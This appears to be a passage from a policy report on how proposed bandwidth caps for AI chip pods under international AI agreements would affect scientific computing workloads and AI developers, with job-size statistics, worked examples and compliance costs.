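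A job that fits inside a pod may still exceed a cap on all traffic, because its files are usually on shared storage outside the pod. Austin and colleagues found that on a typical day, jobs on NERSC's Cori supercomputer read 1.2 petabytes from its main file system and wrote about half as much. The reading alone averages about 1.15 megabytes per second for each of Cori's roughly 12,000 nodes, slightly more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggested limit of 1 megabyte per second. A pod of 64 such nodes would need 74 megabytes per second, nearly 600 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Local copies of shared files would reduce the traffic, but the NERSC figures don't show by how much.

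### CPUs and accelerators

The figures above come mostly from CPUs, which a cap on AI chips would not cover. The relevant jobs are those that run on accelerators, mainly GPUs.

More scientific work is moving to accelerators. By 2018, programs that used 43% of NERSC's node-hours had versions that ran well on GPUs, and programs that used only 10% would need a major effort to convert. One GPU can often replace several CPUs, so a converted job may need fewer chips and fit more easily in a pod, unless researchers use the extra speed to run a larger simulation.

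Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes and 3,072 CPU-only nodes. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 GPU jobs that ran there in March 2025. Of these jobs, 85% used a single node. The single-node jobs averaged about 55 minutes each, or roughly 59,000 node-hours in total, which is 4% of what the GPU nodes could provide in a month. The machine was probably not always full, so their share of the hours actually used would be somewhat higher. The study left out very short jobs and those that barely used their GPUs.

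Small jobs were even more common on a university cluster of 319 GPUs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that 95% of the 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024 requested a single GPU. Multi-GPU jobs used a disproportionate share of the GPU time. Chemists and chemical and biological engineers reserved 61% of GPU time, and computer scientists reserved 5%.

Those requests are an imperfect measure of demand. The median wait to start was about two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for jobs that needed several GPUs, so some researchers may have asked for one GPU to avoid the longer wait. One job in seven ended within a minute without using its GPU. On average, the cluster used 29% of its GPU computing capacity.

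SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, shows a very different pattern because a single project used it to develop a medical language model. The project mainly did continued pretraining, or further training of an existing model on a large amount of new text. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) report in *SAKURAONE* that jobs on a single eight-GPU node made up 77% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on more than 128 GPUs made up 3.3% of the total and used 73% of the time, so jobs that would have fitted in a pod used only 27%.

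Konishi and colleagues also found that in one 64-node job, a single node's total network traffic peaked at about 180 gigabytes per second over a minute, counting both directions. That is 180,000 times the prototype's suggested limit for a node.

The table compares these systems. A dash means that the figure is not available.

| System and period | Chips | Single-node share of jobs | Single-node share of hours | Share of hours in jobs of up to 128 chips |
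|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF machines, January–September 2017 | Mostly CPUs | Over 60% | 21% | – |
| NERSC, 2018 | CPUs | – | 14% or less | At least 44% |
| ARCHER2, October–December 2025 | CPUs | 44% | 9% | 82% |
| Perlmutter GPU nodes, March 2025 | A100 GPUs | 85% | About 4% of capacity | – |
| SAKURAONE, December 2024–March 2025 | H100 GPUs | 77% | 1.8% | 27% |

Even on SAKURAONE, not every job on more than 128 GPUs needed that many. In one benchmark, the team fine-tuned a model of 70 billion parameters by training a small set of added parameters. This took 28 minutes on one node and 1.3 minutes on 96 nodes, but the larger run used about four times as much GPU time. A cap would have slowed the job but reduced the GPU time it used. Continued pretraining is harder to run on fewer GPUs because it requires far more computing. Some of the project's jobs on 17 to 32 nodes already ran for over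 a week.

### How AI developers use their chips

Science uses few accelerators compared with AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Perlmutter's 7,168 GPUs are older and slower than H100s, but even at equal speed they would provide only 0.4% of that capacity. Whether most work on AI chips could continue under a cap therefore depends mainly on what AI developers use the chips for.

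According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Research and development had the larger share in 2024. The split may have changed again in 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing as in 2025.

Large training runs account for only part of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models, and other research.

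The table combines these estimates into a rough breakdown of a large AI developer's computing, assuming that half is inference and that final training takes between 9.6% and 22.6% of the rest.

| Use | Rough share of computing | Splits into independent pieces? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for users | 50% | Yes, between copies of the model |
| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | 39–45% | Partly |
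| Final training runs | 5–11% | No, if they need more than one pod |

The figures come from different companies and years, and the estimates for final training measure spending, not calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so final training probably accounts for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

Inference is easy to split between copies of a model, and according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, it doesn't need the large, centralised infrastructure of big training runs. But each copy has to fit in a pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a single copy can occupy dozens or low hundreds of chips, so a pod of 128 could be too small for some models.

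The middle row is the hardest to classify. Generating synthetic data is a form of inference, so it can run in separate pods. Small experiments can also run one per pod, but experiments at nearly full scale need many linked chips. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at tasks, is only partly separable. Copies of the model can make their attempts independently, but they all need new parameters after each update. For Llama 3.1 405B, that transfer would take 75 days under the strictest limit. The published estimates don't show how much research computing falls into each group.

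How to count this work also depends on the agreement's purpose. If the agreement is meant only to prevent very large training runs, small experiments are legitimate demand, and the cap should leave them unaffected. If it is meant to slow AI research more broadly, the cap would fall short, because much of that research would continue inside pods.

### Computing missing from the statistics

Leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Epoch's later estimates cover five large developers, including OpenAI, which together were using about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. That is roughly 30% of the May total, but their share at either date was probably higher because both totals were growing during the five months between the estimates. OpenAI's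 split between inference and research may not apply to the remaining chips, which include those that cloud companies rent to other customers.

The job-size figures also mostly leave out commercial users of independent computing, because energy companies, film studios and drug companies rarely publish their logs. Eni's description of its newest supercomputer, for example, doesn't include the number of GPUs a typical job uses. Wētā's rendering for *The Way of Water* used 3.3 billion thread-hours on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, about as much as ARCHER2's users were charged for in nearly four months at the late-2025 rate. Little is known about how much rendering, seismic imaging and drug screening now runs on data-centre GPUs.

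## How the wording of a limit changes its cost

At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the connection to full speed at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. They suggest this for AI inference, but scientific users would need the same exception. For work that moves a lot of data, the terms of such exceptions and what counts toward the limit can matter more than the limit itself.

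A draft treaty may allow either a chip-link cap or an all-traffic cap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives) in five. The five aren't fully independent, since Scher is the first-named author of two. One of those two, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that would let a technical body restrict bandwidth "between different chips, or between chips and their data center network". The first restriction would be a chip-link cap, and the second would be close to an all-traffic cap. A government could sign this treaty without knowing which cap its laboratories would face.

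### One job under three kinds of cap

Suppose a laboratory has 1,280 chips and 76,800 independent tasks that each take one chip four hours. Without a cap, the job takes ten days. The table shows how long it takes under different rules if each task reads 10 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of its own data.

| Rule | 10 MB per task | 1 GB per task |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-link cap at any level | 10 days | 10 days |
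| All-traffic cap of 125 KB/s per 128-chip pod | 10 days | 711 days |
| Cluster-size cap of 16 chips, with 80 sites | 10 days | 10 days |
| Cluster-size cap of 16 chips, with one site | 800 days | 800 days |

The effect of the cluster-size cap depends on whether the laboratory can find, power and connect 80 separate sites. If the tasks share a 100-gigabyte reference file, each site needs its own copy, for a total of 8 terabytes.

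The 16-chip figure comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would require owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Larger clusters would remain legal, but the technical body could restrict their links.

A laboratory with independent tasks may not be able to stay below that threshold by dividing its chips among small sites, because the draft's definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. The draft also forbids governments to split up clusters to avoid the rule. Eighty sites working through one queue of tasks arguably meet the definition, and Folding@home's volunteers meet it on a literal reading. Scher and colleagues almost certainly don't intend to include the volunteers, since they chose the threshold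 partly to spare hobbyists. A definition based on how much data the chips exchange with one another would exclude both cases.

The effect of an all-traffic cap also depends on where the traffic is measured. Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and traffic inside it "east-west". Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, classes storage networks as east-west. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at its north-south connection. A bandwidth limit there would not slow a task that reads from a file server in the same building, but nor would it stop the building's chips from training a model together. To prevent that, the limit has to be at each pod's boundary, where an all-traffic cap also counts data read from the file server.

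### A ten-minute window every 48 hours

Scher and Thiergart don't say how long the high-speed window should last. If it lasts ten minutes at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, the fast setting of the switch they describe, the pod can move 30 terabytes. That averages about 174 megabytes per second over 48 hours. The permanent link, running at 125 kilobytes per second, adds only 21.6 gigabytes over the same 48 hours, less than 0.1% of the total.

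The window therefore sets the data budget. Raising the permanent limit to 1 megabyte per second would add 151 gigabytes every 48 hours, whereas lengthening the window by one minute would add 3 terabytes. Scientific users would gain more by negotiating for a longer window than for a higher permanent limit.

Each chip in a 128-chip pod would get an average of 1.4 megabytes per second, which is enough for the drug screen and the neutrino simulation described earlier but not for the LHC analysis test. Genomics would keep the pod only partly busy. One window could deliver about 600 genomes at 50 gigabytes each, while the pod could analyse about 1,740 in 48 hours at the speed of the Italian Institute of Technology's pipeline. A 29-minute window would keep the pod fully busy.

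A window is also safer than a permanent link with the same average speed. A permanent link at 174 megabytes per second would provide 13 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart estimate low-communication training needs. With a window, pods would have to wait two days between large exchanges. Llama's original training run completed about 28,000 steps in two days, while the longest interval between exchanges in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite was 500 steps. A two-day wait would disrupt the processing of a batch of genomes much less than a training run.

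Some scientific work is also urgent. If a hospital's sequencing machine finishes a patient's genome just after a window closes, the data must wait two days for the next one, though sending it over the slow link would take 4.6 days. Adaptive work is also delayed if the analysis between rounds happens outside the pod. At one round per window, the 22 opening rounds of the coronavirus spike simulations would have taken about six weeks.

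Scheduling the windows looks manageable. Forty-eight hours contain 288 ten-minute slots, so a single 400-gigabit connection could serve 288 pods in turn, or nearly 37,000 chips. Eni's newest supercomputer would be divided into about 109 pods and use the connection for 18 hours out of every 48. Opening one pod at a time would also prevent pods from using their windows to exchange data directly. But somebody would have to open, close and check about 55 switches a day at that site, unless the parties trusted an automatic system to do it.

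Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a simpler exception, limiting the total over a longer period and allowing occasional bursts. This removes some of the waiting but doesn't increase the total data allowed. At an average of 125 kilobytes per second, even a pod that received its whole 48-hour allowance at once would get less than half the data for one genome.

### Storage inside the pod

A window is useful only if the pod can store the data. Thirty terabytes spread over 16 eight-chip servers is about 1.9 terabytes each, which is not much for a modern server, but storage may also be limited. Lucid Computing recommends that owners declare each pod's storage and that the rules cap it and include it in inspections, because extra storage could help a pod take part in training a model too large for its memory. Its example pod has 72 chips and 4 terabytes of fast storage. A 400-gigabit window would fill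 that in 80 seconds, and the pod would have no room to load more data during the rest of the ten minutes.

Lucid's bandwidth limit is 1,000 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. It allows each pod 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid set this limit by estimating the most data a pod could need for inference, including requests with many images, and allowing at least twice that. At that rate, a pod could receive a genome in under seven minutes.

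A genomics pipeline still could not run in such a pod, because Lucid wants each pod to be a "pure inference appliance" that accepts requests to an AI model and returns the answers. Lucid acknowledges that this would disrupt work that needs direct access to stored data or runs other tools inside the pod. This software rule would matter more to a scientific user than the thousandfold difference in bandwidth.

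### Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data

Scher and Thiergart would ideally set different limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, so a regulator could relax one and keep the other strict. Relaxing the incoming limit carries less risk. Training across pods needs traffic in both directions, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one.

A limit that allowed fast input but only slow output would suit workloads that take in much more data than they send out. Five terabytes of seismic recordings could enter a pod quickly, and the resulting 4-gigabyte model of the ground could leave in about nine hours at 125 kilobytes per second. Drug screening and genomics would benefit in the same way, as long as users kept the intermediate files inside the pod.

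The arrangement would not help users whose main difficulty is sending data out, such as a laboratory returning long molecular simulations or a film studio exporting separate layers for compositing. Nor would it help AI services that generate images or video. Scher and Thiergart suggest that models could still accept images and video under such a rule but might have to answer only in text.

### A checked storage server

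Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest loading model files onto a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier would check the files there and, if they are allowed, let them enter the pod faster than the normal limit.

In science, this would work best for widely shared files that rarely change, such as the reference genome or a library of molecules. The verifier could keep a list of approved files and identify each by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.

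New data would be harder to check. Every patient's genome is a new file, and a hospital may be unwilling to let foreign inspectors read it. An oil company would probably object to showing them its seismic recordings. Even if inspectors could read a file, they might not be able to tell what it is for, because a seismic gradient looks much like a language model's.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body restrict the numerical precision of chips, to distinguish AI from other computing. AI programs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific programs need 64. A regulator could perhaps allow a pod faster links if its chips worked efficiently only with 64-bit numbers. This would not help everybody, since seismic imaging, for example, often uses 32-bit numbers.

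### The cost of complying

Even if these remedies kept every chip busy, owners and governments would have to pay for them. Scher and Thiergart expect the special switches to cost little to develop, because manufacturers could adapt existing equipment. They also expect inspectors to add to the cost, and warn that physical security could be expensive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists in-person audits, surveillance cameras and cable inspections among the ways to verify such limits. A university with 300 chips would need much of the same equipment as a company with 3,000, so the cost per chip would probably be highest at small sites.

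Small sites might have to close, because the draft treaty may require owners of small clusters to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. They are probably right for many laboratories. A sequencing machine that produces 15 megabytes per second needs a steady 120 megabits per second to a distant site, which a good university connection can provide. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that agree to move.

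Routine maintenance would also become slower. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moves AI chips to another site. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction.

The rule on sharing a building could be more disruptive. Under the draft, governments should try to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except for equipment the chips need. NERSC's Perlmutter supercomputer has more CPU-only nodes than GPU nodes, and the CPU-only nodes would be hard to describe as mere support equipment. In their notes, Scher and colleagues concede that the rule isn't strictly necessary and that separating the hardware could be more inconvenient than inspecting a mixed site. Leaving out the rule would spare research centres a large expense.

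### Stricter limits and wider exemptions

Monitoring an interconnect cap would cost considerably more if a rival government had to trust the results, because that would require switches, cameras and inspectors. Supporters regard caps as a cheap and simple check. People without technical training can understand the rule, and the monitoring software counts bytes without reading them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install this software in a couple of person-weeks without buying hardware, but they admit that an owner could easily fool it.

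Critics reply that slow links become a weaker barrier as training methods need less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable". They still see some near-term benefit, but only if the limits are combined with measures that track or limit total computing.

If the critics are right, a regulator has to tighten the limit to keep the barrier effective, and more scientific work will then exceed the cap. The job with 10-megabyte tasks takes ten days under the original cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which doesn't slow it, but would take 71 days under a cap of 12.5 kilobytes per second. Also shortening the windows would remove the main remedy for data-heavy work.

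The effect of a limit also depends on how many chips it allows in a pod. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that their draft allows for training a new model. By the same calculation, a 128-chip pod would take about three months, without exchanging anything with other pods. Enforcing that threshold would therefore require smaller pods or close monitoring of the activity inside each pod. Smaller pods would help independent tasks, because 16 chips sharing 125 kilobytes per second would each get eight times as much as 128 chips would. They would hurt tightly coupled jobs that need between 17 and 128 chips, as well as AI models too large for 16.

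Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as violations require less computing, because more people could then commit them. They considered only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles, so their comparison doesn't show how much a stricter regime would cost people who aren't training AI.

Loosening the rules makes the check less reliable. Lucid estimates that, with its limit of 1 gigabit per second, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would require at least 350 times as much chip time as usual. This minimum falls in proportion as the limit rises, so at 10 gigabits per second it would be only 35 times.

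Exemptions for particular users would be narrower than a higher limit for everyone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator with unusual needs negotiate its own threshold, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that some pods could handle larger files under extra oversight. An exempt genomics laboratory could then work at full speed, but inspectors would have to verify that it was analysing genomes.
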